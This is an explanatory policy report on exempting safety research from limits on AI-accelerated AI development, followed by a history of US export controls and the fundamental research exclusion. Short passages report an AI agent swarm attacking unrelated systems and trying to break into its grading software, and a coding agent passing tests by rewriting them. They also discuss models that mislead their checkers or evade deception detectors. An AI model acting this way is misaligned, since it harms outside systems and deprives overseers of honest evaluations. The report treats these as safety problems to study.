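# Exempting Safety Research from Limits on AI-Accelerated AI Development

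## What would be restricted, and what would be exempt?

A safety-research exemption is a provision in a limit on AI development that lets work on making AI less dangerous continue while other work slows or pauses. The limits discussed here apply to AI-accelerated AI development, which is the use of AI models to do the research and engineering that produces more capable AI models. In 2026, employees and executives of the leading AI companies called for limits on this practice. On 30 November, one of those companies, Anthropic, announced a small limit on itself and exempted safety research. Governments have similarly tried to leave ordinary science alone when restricting weapons technology, cryptography and research on dangerous pathogens.

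### How AI models help to build their successors

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model performs well on its training data. Engineers first collect and filter that data. They then run pretraining, a long and expensive phase in which the model learns to predict the data. In further training, the model attempts tasks, and software or people grade the results. Researchers also run many small experiments to find out which changes are worth making at full scale. Most of this work is writing code, running it and interpreting the results.

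AI models now do much of the work of AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that models now produced most of the code at the leading AI companies, though they could hardly program four years earlier. In a later essay, quoted at length in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Amodei describes a wide range of such help. At one end are tasks that AI companies have given to models for years, such as speeding up the mathematical operations on their chips or writing code to filter data. At the other end is a model that builds its successor on its own, which builds the next one, with no human taking part or understanding what happens. Amodei says that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon.

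That far end is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which each generation of AI does much or all of the work of building the next. Amodei uses the term for the whole range and calls the extreme case "full RSI". A ban on recursive self-improvement in his broad sense would outlaw tools that every large AI company uses daily.

Some evidence suggests that AI help is already speeding up AI development. In late November the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be accelerating development. The institute called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go. The prime minister read out the letter in an exchange published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Earlier that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates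 AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research is work that makes AI models able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. The chip routines in Amodei's list are a clear example. If a model rewrites a routine so that the same training run needs fewer hours on the same chips, the company can use the saved hours for a bigger run.

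Safety research is work meant to make AI models less dangerous. One large branch, alignment, tries to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an alignment failure from 2026, which Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents (models that act on computers over many steps) attacked systems that had nothing to do with their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to break into the software that was grading them. Alignment research includes finding out which part of the training rewarded such behaviour and changing the training until the behaviour stops.

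Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it computes its outputs. In 2024 Anthropic researchers located a pattern of internal activity in one of their Claude models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the pattern, the model mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers hope that similar methods could expose something harmful, such as an intention to deceive, in a model whose answers look fine.

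The last two items on the usual list are evaluation and monitoring. Evaluators measure what a model can and will do. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, points to two such tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, as evidence that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. Monitoring means watching a model at work, typically with other software that flags suspicious actions. Security, which includes protecting a model's weights from thieves and filtering out requests from criminals, is a separate field, though companies tend to fund and discuss it alongside safety research.

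### From the employees' letter to the fourteen-day wait

The first demand for a way to slow AI development came from employees of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. On 28 July 2026 they published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement a few paragraphs long. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported signatures from staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the total later reached 1,171. Signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, as well as Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic.

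The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone at once, but they did not ask for a slowdown. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has these tools yet. They included no exemption for safety research, but they wrote that the time gained by slowing down would be for dealing with emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight.

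Amodei made the same link in September, in much more detail. He gave two reasons for slowing how quickly models gain capabilities. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was that the swarm incident had persuaded him that a more capable swarm, if no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an arrangement with authoritarian states. He added that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress.

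The September essay also contains the best case for an exemption, although Amodei presents it as a case for slowing down at all. He writes that when people proposed a pause in 2023, it was hard to say what anyone would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their alignment to doing human psychology on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a limit that also kept safety researchers away from the newest models would waste much of the extra time it provided. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is less hopeful. He calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous" and thinks that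 reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown.

On 30 November Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) names five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Only the speed limit bears directly on research. It would impose a waiting period after training, during which nobody could use a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" for capabilities research, that is, to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first and would let a qualified government agency lengthen the period substantially.

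Anthropic then adopted a shorter version as an experiment. Whenever it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The commitment restricts only this kind of research, which implies that other research, including safety research, is exempt. On that reading, an Anthropic employee may use the new model on the first day after training to find deception in other models, but not to make the next model cheaper to train.

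Two other measures in the same essay are easy to confuse with the wait, but neither treats research differently based on its purpose. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Critics mostly objected to the number. Häggström had compared the September plan to a driver near the Grand Canyon, in thick fog, who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when only stopping would be safe. After reading the November essay, Häggström changed the slower speed from 50 to 85. Lifland was more supportive, calling waiting periods promising and the 14 days "non-negligible", but wanted the legal period to be longer than 90 days.

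A few hours after Amodei's statement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, quotes the accompanying principle that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. She also reports that OpenAI has delayed its next flagship model in a similar way to Anthropic. Limiting how capable a model may be differs from limiting how a company does its research, and the principles she quotes include no equivalent of Anthropic's wait.

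The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI may be nearing a point where it improves itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails on which he wants international agreement. People should be able to direct AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should be able to check on developers, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham wants Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to produce a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The guardrails are broad, and neither require nor rule out a waiting period.

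### Other forms a limit could take

A waiting period restricts one use of one model for a fixed time. The other designs under discussion restrict other things, and each would place the exemption differently.

A compute cap, the approach Lifland's group prefers, limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to capabilities research. Safety research does not count towards the cap, so the exemption is built in. In practice, the dispute would be over how companies classify their experiments, since any experiment recorded as alignment work falls outside the cap.

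A freeze on the models allowed for research sets a fixed list of models, or a maximum level of capability, and bars the people and automated agents doing capabilities research from using anything beyond it. It works like a waiting period with no end date. If safety research were exempt, two groups in the same company would be using different generations of models, and the gap would widen for as long as the freeze lasted. The temptation to describe other projects as safety research would grow as the exempt group's models improved.

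Amodei would rather have the government block the training or deployment of models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei is also open to limits on research computing but is more "enthusiastic" about training pauses, because they give companies a reason to build safer technology. Lifland thinks this is the wrong approach for now. It requires no test of what counts as safety research, but when a regulator blocks a training run, no one, including safety researchers, has a new model to study.

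The oldest design is the export control, a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge reach foreign countries or persons. The exporter tells an agency what will go to whom and for what use, and the agency approves the transaction, refuses it or attaches conditions. US rules define "technology" as the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item, so a blueprint, a manual or an engineer's spoken advice can need a licence even if the item itself never leaves the factory. The United States already controls exports of advanced AI chips, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so. A control on the knowledge of how to train a frontier model would use the same licensing process and meet the same difficulty with researchers, who publish, travel and employ foreigners.

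That history is the nearest thing to a test of the 2026 proposals, because Anthropic's wait is days old and has no record to examine. Most regulation deals with substances and machines, which an inspector can count, whereas a limit on capabilities research deals with what people may find out and with which tools. The officials who wrote the older controls on knowledge also had to describe the dangerous knowledge and find a workable test for exempting the rest. Some chose the researcher's intention to publish, others the purpose of the work or the nationality of the person receiving it. An export control governs who receives knowledge, while a waiting period governs how a company produces it. But under either kind of rule, people need to know in advance whether a project is restricted, and they may drop or alter lawful work if they cannot tell.

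### Shared models, staff and computers

Restricted and exempt AI work share nearly everything, including staff, chips and models. Staff can move easily between the two. Anthropic says it used its delay to shift people towards security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Deutscher reports that it plans to reassign more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team. These engineers could move back just as easily. A cluster that runs an interpretability experiment in the morning can test a cheaper training method in the afternoon. The new model, the subject of the 14-day wait, gives the same answer to a question about training code however the person asking intends to use it.

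Safety and capabilities research also overlap in their results. Suppose that, in the first week after a new model is trained, an Anthropic engineer asks it why an older coding agent passes its tests by rewriting them. The model finds the flaw in the training setup and the engineer fixes it. The agent stops cheating, which is an alignment success, but it also starts solving the problems it used to dodge, which makes it a better programmer and more useful for building the next model. Anthropic's commitment covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so this work is allowed because the engineer's aim was safety. Amodei's proposed law covers using a model "to enhance" capabilities, which a regulator could interpret as referring to either purpose or result. If the regulator went by result, the repair would have to wait 60 to 90 days.

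## How does US law exempt fundamental research?

US export law exempts research if the researchers are free to publish the results and intend to do so, regardless of the aim of the work or how dangerous the results are. Under this provision, called the fundamental research exclusion, export controls don't apply to the results at all, so researchers need no licence to share them with foreigners. The exclusion grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s, when federal officials began to apply export rules to scientific meetings.

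### Licences for conferences, 1980 to 1982

In 1976 a Defense Department task force led by J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, argued that export controls should focus on design and manufacturing know-how instead of finished products. *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (Wallerstein, 1982) traces how Congress took up this view in the Export Administration Act of 1979. The rules on arms exports already covered disclosing technical data to foreigners at briefings and symposia inside the United States, so a scientific talk could count as an export.

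In February 1980 the government told the American Vacuum Society that it would need an export licence to admit scientists from communist countries to a conference on bubble memory, a way of storing computer data in tiny magnetised regions. Physics Today reported in 1981 that the society had to "disinvite" several of them. Also in February 1980, according to Wallerstein, the State Department told the organisers of a larger meeting on fusion research that eight Soviet scientists would not get visas.

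In the autumn, FBI agents asked two organisers of the society's national symposium whether it was officially an open meeting. The symposium went ahead as planned because it happened to be one of the few meetings whose proceedings the society published. Openness was already the test, though few scientists would have known to plan for it.

The largest confrontation came in August 1982, when the Defense Department objected, shortly before an optics meeting in San Diego, to papers based on research it had funded. Corson's *What price security?* puts the number withdrawn at nearly 150, many of which officials later cleared, while a list by Robert Park of the American Physical Society, reprinted by the National Academies, gives 100 out of 700. One speaker, Hajime Sakai, received a last-minute order not to present two papers, which he told Ackland and Atlas (1982), in *U.S. Effort to Protect Research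 May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, drew on open literature. Controls could also produce odd results at meetings that went ahead. An official of the Optical Society of America told Physics Today that the technical session at one meeting contained no hint of the state of the art, yet anyone could see the latest development in a hall nearby.

### The Corson report

The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, had meanwhile sponsored a National Academies study of the problem. The resulting report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), is usually known as the Corson report after the study's chairman, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University.

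The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, much of it useful to its armed forces, and that some exchange visitors were gathering intelligence. But it found that very little had leaked through universities and open scientific communication. The panel worried more about the practical skill a visitor could pick up from a long stay on a research project. It also considered the harms of controls, including slower research and fewer well-trained scientists. It preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy, reasoning that the United States would stay ahead by discovering things faster and that open discussion helped it do so.

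The panel therefore recommended no restrictions on any area of university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

- It is developing quickly, and basic findings soon turn into applications.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Acquiring it would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage.
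- The United States is the only source, or any friendly countries that also have it guard it equally well.

If China replaces the Soviet Union in the criteria, some methods for training frontier AI models might meet the first three. Any method that Chinese laboratories had found themselves would fail the fourth.

Even when a technology met all four criteria, the National Academies panel did not want automatic secrecy. If research would clearly lead to military products in a short time, the government should consider classifying it, which bars everyone without authorisation from seeing it. For the few remaining "gray area" cases, the panel proposed written agreements with strict limits. The government could bar citizens of designated countries from working directly on a project it funded, but it could not bar them from the building or from classes. It could also ask to see certain manuscripts,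 which the author would send to the agency and the publisher at the same time. The agency would then have 60 days to request changes but no power to order them.

The panel opposed using export rules for this grey area, partly because scientists found them vague and hard to understand. The Defense Department's list of militarily critical technologies, which was supposed to guide export controls, was about 700 pages long. Part of it was classified, so a physicist might not be allowed to check whether a topic was on it.

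### The 1985 directive

Restrictions continued after the report. In 1983 and 1984, the University of Maryland and the University of California, Los Angeles, held short courses on metal composites that were open only to US citizens. The Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark* described how the Pentagon restricted about 30 papers at another optics meeting in April 1985. Some authors could not speak at all, and others could speak only if the organisers kept foreign citizens out. As a condition of their grants, these scientists had accepted prepublication review, in which a sponsor sees a paper before it is published.

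President Reagan set the general policy that September with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), an instruction to federal agencies. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, where secrecy is normal. An applied project therefore counts as fundamental if researchers in the field ordinarily publish such work, while a highly theoretical one may not count if a company keeps it private.

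The policy was that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security required control over federally funded work at universities and laboratories, the government was to use classification. An agency had to decide whether to classify before it awarded a grant or contract, and to review its awards periodically afterwards. On paper, this largely eliminated the panel's grey area. It also let scientists know before they began their research whether it would be restricted, which the San Diego speakers had not known.

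Scientists were pleased with the directive. A Physics Today editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called it a milestone but added that its value would have to be proven in practice. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole. The directive's last clause does leave one, because it permits restrictions on unclassified research "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export controls rest on statutes. A scientist with unclassified results therefore still had to check what the export regulations exempted.

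### The rule as it stands

Two sets of export regulations matter here. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most civilian technology and anything with both civilian and military uses, and an agency of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), enforces them. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. Nearly all AI research would fall under the EAR, if under either.

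BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), in a section rewritten in 2016, defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics, in fields where people ordinarily publish their results and share them widely. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The definition does not mention universities, so a company's laboratory can qualify. The arms rules are narrower, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022) requires fundamental research to take place at an accredited institution of higher learning in the United States. A company or an independent testing group can still escape the arms rules by publishing its work, but it cannot claim this exclusion while the work is under way.

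**Intent to publish.** The EAR does not cover technology or software that arises during, or results from, fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, this holds even if no journal ever accepts the research. Researchers may also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers if they intend to make it public once it is accepted. The exclusion does not apply to controlled technology supplied for the research.

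Researchers must intend to publish their results and be free to do so. A sponsor may review a paper before publication solely to protect patent rights, if the review causes only a temporary delay. It may also review the paper solely to check that it does not accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor provided. Federal agencies and federally funded research centres may use their own systems to clear their scientists' papers. Researchers who voluntarily submit work for government review keep the exclusion if they release the work in line with the outcome.

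Researchers lose the exclusion if a sponsor can veto publication, because they are then not free to publish. If the US government funds the work, the results count as fundamental research only if the researchers have also satisfied any specific security conditions of the kinds BIS lists, such as limits on showing drafts to foreigners or a ban on foreigners joining the project. A contract that only reminds researchers that export laws exist does not remove the exclusion.

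The arms rules are worded more strictly. University research is not fundamental research if "the University or its researchers" accept other restrictions on publishing the results. A professor who accepts such restrictions in a side letter with a sponsor could thus lose the exclusion, even if the project's main contract has none. Federally funded research also loses it if specific controls on access and dissemination apply. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) tells its staff more simply that they must not accept sponsor or government approval of publications, or citizenship limits on the team.

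Under the EAR, results that lost the exemption because of a restriction qualify again if the restriction expires or the sponsor removes it. Conversely, results of ordinary open research can become subject to the regulations once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary.

These conditions are much easier to apply than a test of purpose. A university lawyer can read a contract and see who may block publication, without judging what the scientists hope to achieve or what someone else might do with the result. But an apparently minor contract term can change the legal position of an entire project.

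### Disputes since 2001

After the September 2001 attacks, officials again looked for a category between classified and unrestricted. That November, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, wrote that NSDD-189 would remain in effect. Yet in March 2002 the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, told agencies to safeguard "sensitive but unclassified" information, a label with no single definition. The presidents of the National Academies replied in October that such vague criteria would stifle scientific creativity and weaken national security.

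The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* noted that some of the publications causing alarm came from fields that classification and export controls had not traditionally covered. It was unclear how well those tools would work there, and people disagreed about whether selective classification was enough.

A standard clause in Defense Department contracts required contractors to get approval before releasing unclassified information about their work. A university that accepted the clause gave the government a say over publication, which put the exclusion at risk. The department later added an exception for fundamental research, but a contracting officer had to agree in writing that the project qualified. A company could also pass such a clause on to a university it hired as a subcontractor.

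By 2019 the main worry was China's influence on American laboratories. The NSF asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, to study it. *Fundamental Research Security*, published that December, treated undisclosed foreign commitments chiefly as a matter of research integrity and recommended fuller disclosure. It also urged the NSF to support reaffirming the principles of NSDD-189. By then "controlled unclassified information" had replaced the older label, and JASON advised against using it to restrict areas of fundamental research.

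The 1985 directive still appears to be in force in December 2026. The exclusion was in the EAR as of 17 August, and there is no public sign that the Trump administration has revoked the directive. But the administration now relies on other tools. The research-security section of the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, builds on National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 and does not mention NSDD-189. The memorandum, from January 2021, requires influential participants in federally funded research to disclose possible conflicts of interest. The strategy would also deny fundamental research funding to "high-risk entities", including companies on a list of Chinese military companies. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) highlights the strategy's plans for automated vetting of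 research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects.

On the day the strategy came out, the Pentagon said it had told 30 academic institutions to review their foreign ties. They risked losing federal money if they didn't, and by October some were cutting those ties, according to Peck (2026), *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*. The government can apply this pressure without classifying research or requiring an export licence. A university may be free to publish a joint paper with a foreign laboratory and still decide that the partnership isn't worth risking its federal money.

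These policies treat AI safety work both as fundamental research to fund and as a technology critical to national security. The White House's budget and science offices, OMB and OSTP (2025), named the interpretability and controllability of AI systems as priorities for federal investment in fundamental research. The following August's strategy listed "Interpretability and control" among the technologies critical to national security. Listing a subject does not place it under export control, and the list is partly meant to steer research funding. But officials who want more open research on interpretability now also have a formal reason to protect it from foreign rivals.

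### The same result at a university and at a company

Suppose a university group with an NSF grant discovers a pattern of internal activity that appears when an AI model is about to mislead the person checking its work, and writes software to detect it. The work is computer science, people in the field ordinarily publish such findings, the grant contains no restrictions, and the group plans to post a paper and the code. The finding and the software are therefore outside the EAR from the start, and a member can send the draft to a co-author in another country months before publication.

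Suppose an AI company lent the group the model and wants to see the paper before it is published. The exclusion still applies if the company checks only for its own confidential details. But if the agreement lets the company block the paper because the findings are embarrassing, the group is no longer free to publish and the exclusion does not apply, whatever the company decides.

A safety team inside an AI company makes the same discovery with its own model, but the company decides not to publish it. The company may have a good safety reason, since a detailed account of the detector could help someone train a model that evades it. Once the company makes that decision, the result can no longer count as fundamental research, whatever the reason for the secrecy.

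The immediate consequences may be small. BIS warns that being "subject to the EAR" does not by itself mean that an export needs a licence. The company would first ask whether its result meets the regulations' definition of "technology". A general observation about how models behave might not, while instructions for building the detector are more likely to. If the result is technology but is not on the Commerce Control List, it is classified as EAR99, and the company can send it to most destinations without a licence. The difference between the university and the company would matter much more if the government added knowledge of how to train or modify frontier models to the list. The company might then need permission to share its detector with a safety team abroad, while the university could post an identical one online.

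US law treats capabilities research the same way. If the university group had found a way to train models with half the computing power, it could publish the method and tell anyone about it. The table compares the EAR with Anthropic's 14-day wait, assuming that the wait exempts all safety research.

| Piece of work | Under the EAR | During Anthropic's wait |
|---|---|---|
| Deception detector, for publication | Excluded | May use the new model |
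| Deception detector, kept secret | Can be subject to the rules | May use the new model |
| Cheaper training method, for publication | Excluded | May not use the new model |
| Cheaper training method, kept secret | Can be subject to the rules | May not use the new model |

The two tests agree only on the published detector and the secret training method. A limit on AI development that used the openness test would let a company use its newest model for capabilities research as long as it intended to publish the results, while safety researchers who had to keep a detector secret would have to wait to use that model.

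The original argument for openness is also weaker when the aim is to slow AI development. The Corson panel wanted American science to move quickly, and it accepted that rivals would read some of the results because it judged that secrecy would harm the United States more. A waiting period is meant to slow one kind of research. A company that publishes an efficient training method can speed up its competitors as well, so an exemption for published work would exempt some of the research most likely to make the limit ineffective.

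## What do deemed-export rules do inside a laboratory?

The fundamental research exclusion lets a university group publish its results and discuss them with anyone, but it gives much less protection to the work that produces them. Laboratories depend on equipment, software and technical knowledge, some of which are on the government's control lists. If a professor explains a listed machine to a foreign student, the university may need an export licence, even if neither the student nor the machine leaves the building. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is called a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's country.

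### Who needs a licence

BIS's *Export* (2016), a section of the EAR, defines a deemed export. The definition covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that a computer runs. A foreign engineer may therefore need a licence to read a controlled program's source code but not to run the program.

A release can take place in conversation or in writing. According to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, it can also take place when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals controlled technology. If a visitor walks past a machine and learns nothing about how it works, no release has occurred.

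The rule applies to tourists, students, visiting scholars and employees. BIS exempts only US citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders) and protected persons such as refugees. It treats explaining a technology to anyone else as exporting it to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The explanation requires a licence if sending the same technology to that country would.

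The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004) gives the example of someone born in Iran who is now a Canadian citizen. The person counts as Canadian, and most technology can go to Canada without a licence. The arms regulations (ITAR) are stricter because they count every country in which the person has ever held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

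Until 1994, a release inside the United States counted as an export only if the person making it knew or intended that the information would go abroad. BIS removed that condition while clarifying the wording for industry, but it still applied similar reasoning in some cases. Between October 1999 and June 2003, it approved 78 of 107 applications for Iranian and Iraqi nationals, despite a general policy of refusing exports to both countries. It relied on a 1997 legal opinion that a ban on exports to Iran did not cover sharing information with someone outside Iran who was not known to be taking it there.

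BIS refuses few applications of any kind. In fiscal year 2003 it processed 846 deemed-export applications, approved 777, rejected nine and returned the rest without a decision. Four companies filed more than 60% of the 846. Many licences came with conditions, such as requiring the employer to monitor the foreign national's work on powerful computers, but BIS told the inspectors that it lacked the resources to check compliance.

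### Free results and controlled equipment

The fundamental research exclusion covers technology that a laboratory's research produces, but a note in BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* says that it does not cover controlled technology "released to conduct fundamental research".

Biologists grow microbes for ordinary research in tanks called fermenters. Someone could also use a fermenter to grow germs for a weapon, so the Commerce Control List includes technology for fermenters of 20 litres or more. A university can publish everything it learns about the microbes in the tank, but it may need a licence to give a foreign student controlled technology about the tank itself, however open the research is.

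In 2004, most of the academic and federal officials whom the inspector general's staff interviewed had never considered that instructions for using equipment might be an export, and others believed that the exclusion covered the instructions too. The staff visited nine universities, at least two of which had fermentation facilities, with tanks of 250 and 300 litres. Students, researchers and employees could usually enter these facilities. At the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, the inspectors found a listed machine tool of a kind that can make precision parts for missiles. The laboratory that housed it had about 45 foreign guest researchers, and it was unclear which of them had access to the machine or its manual.

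### The dispute over "use", 2004 to 2007

The EAR controls technology for the "development", "production" or "use" of listed items. It defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Some senior licensing officials at BIS read the "and" literally, so they counted information as "use" technology only if it covered all six activities.

The inspector general objected that hardly anyone in a laboratory does all six. A student might operate and clean a fermenter, but a technician would install it and the manufacturer would overhaul it. The inspectors wrote that the literal reading made such technology almost impossible to control. At the end of the inspection, senior BIS officials agreed with them that "and" should be read as "and/or".

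In March 2005 BIS asked for public comments on the inspector general's recommendations. BIS's *Revision and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2005) was an advance notice, a step before a formal proposal, and it described three main changes:

- BIS would replace "and" with "or" in the definition of "use", so that any one of the six activities would be enough.
- A person's country of birth would decide whether a licence was necessary, regardless of later citizenship.
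- Official guidance would warn that a foreign graduate student doing fundamental research might still need a licence for technology to use the equipment.

The first and third changes together alarmed universities most. Under the existing guidance, a foreign student could work in a laboratory without a licence if the research was fundamental. Under the new wording, teaching a Chinese doctoral student to run a large fermenter could require a licence, and so could teaching the next student.

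Universities had objected before the notice. The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR) and the Association of American Universities wrote in their *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004) that the recommendations caused "grave concern". BIS then received 311 comments, including some from 88 academic institutions, and summarised them in the Federal Register (2006). Almost everyone who discussed the country-of-birth test opposed it. Companies feared it would break anti-discrimination laws, and many commenters argued that a person's chosen citizenship is a better indicator of loyalty than their country of birth.

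Commenters on the definition of "use" pointed out that the inspectors had not found a single case in which controlled "use" technology had illegally reached a foreign national. Many predicted a chilling effect, in which researchers would give up or alter lawful work because they feared or misread the rule. Commenters often gave the number of foreigners at their institutions, but BIS noted that they generally did not say how many pieces of controlled equipment they had, so nobody could calculate how many licences the change would require. Some companies expected little difference because they already read the definition as if it said "or".

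BIS withdrew the notice on 31 May 2006. It kept citizenship and permanent residency as the test and ruled that all six activities must be present, rejecting the reading its own officials had accepted two years earlier. BIS explained that the control dated from the Cold War, when the worry was that communist countries would copy Western machines. Someone who knows how to do all six things to a machine may know enough to build another or improve it, whereas someone who only operates it does not. BIS also accepted that using "or" would produce many more applications without a matching benefit to security.

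Some universities had objected on principle, arguing that licences for equipment technology conflicted with NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on fundamental research. BIS rejected this argument in the Federal Register, replying that the directive concerned the products of research and that export controls fell under its exception for statutes anyway. Critics had noticed that loophole when the directive first appeared.

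In a working laboratory, much of the practical relief comes from the definition of "use" rather than from the exclusion. Caltech's *Frequently Asked Questions* says researchers typically operate, maintain and perhaps repair a fermenter, which is fewer than the six activities the definition requires. That definition would not help a student who received the design drawings, because technology for developing or producing the machine can be controlled without any such combination.

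BIS gave the larger questions to a new panel, whose members it had sought through *Deemed Export Advisory Committee (DEAC); Notice of Recruitment of Private-Sector Members* (2006). Norman Augustine, the retired head of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, chaired it. In *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), the panel unanimously concluded that the government needed an entirely new approach. It thought adversaries could get most of the knowledge elsewhere, and it noticed an obvious way around the "use" test: two people could learn three of the six activities each and so acquire all six between them without a licence. The panel also considered the nationality test weak, because most of the export violations it knew of involved US citizens, to whom the rule does not apply.

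The committee wanted to protect a short list of highly sensitive technologies more strictly and control much less of the rest. It proposed a seven-step process that began by assessing an individual's probable loyalty, based partly on country of birth and past residence. A later step was to determine whether the activity was fundamental research. This step would have ended the distinction between results and knowledge of the equipment, but only for people who had passed the earlier checks. The committee advised the government to keep the "and", which people at least understood, if it rejected the plan.

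In February 2008, BIS said it had finished reviewing the advice and was consulting other agencies, according to Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased*. The proposed replacement never took effect. The rule still goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and the exclusion still does not cover technology supplied for the research.

### The Roth case

The best-known prosecution of an academic for sharing technical data with foreign students came under the arms regulations, not the Commerce Department's rule. John Reece Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasma, an electrically charged gas. He also part-owned Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small company that won an Air Force contract in 2004 to develop plasma devices for steering military drones. The appeals court's opinion, *United States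 v. Roth* (Martin, 2011), describes the case.

Roth wanted two graduate students on the second phase of the project: Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, who was Chinese. Daniel Sherman, a former student of Roth's who helped run the company, objected to Dai. Roth and Sherman agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. The separation did not last, and Dai began to receive the weekly technical reports. Dai also worked with the Force Stand, a device for testing the plasma actuators. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to it several times.

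In 2006 Roth proposed Nourgostar as Dai's replacement, and the question went to Robin Witherspoon, the university's export control officer. Roth told her that the subject was in the public domain. Witherspoon concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase on his upcoming lecture tour of China. He took a printed weekly report and electronic copies of other project documents, though nobody opened the electronic files during the trip. In China, he had Dai send a paper containing project data to a Chinese professor's email address.

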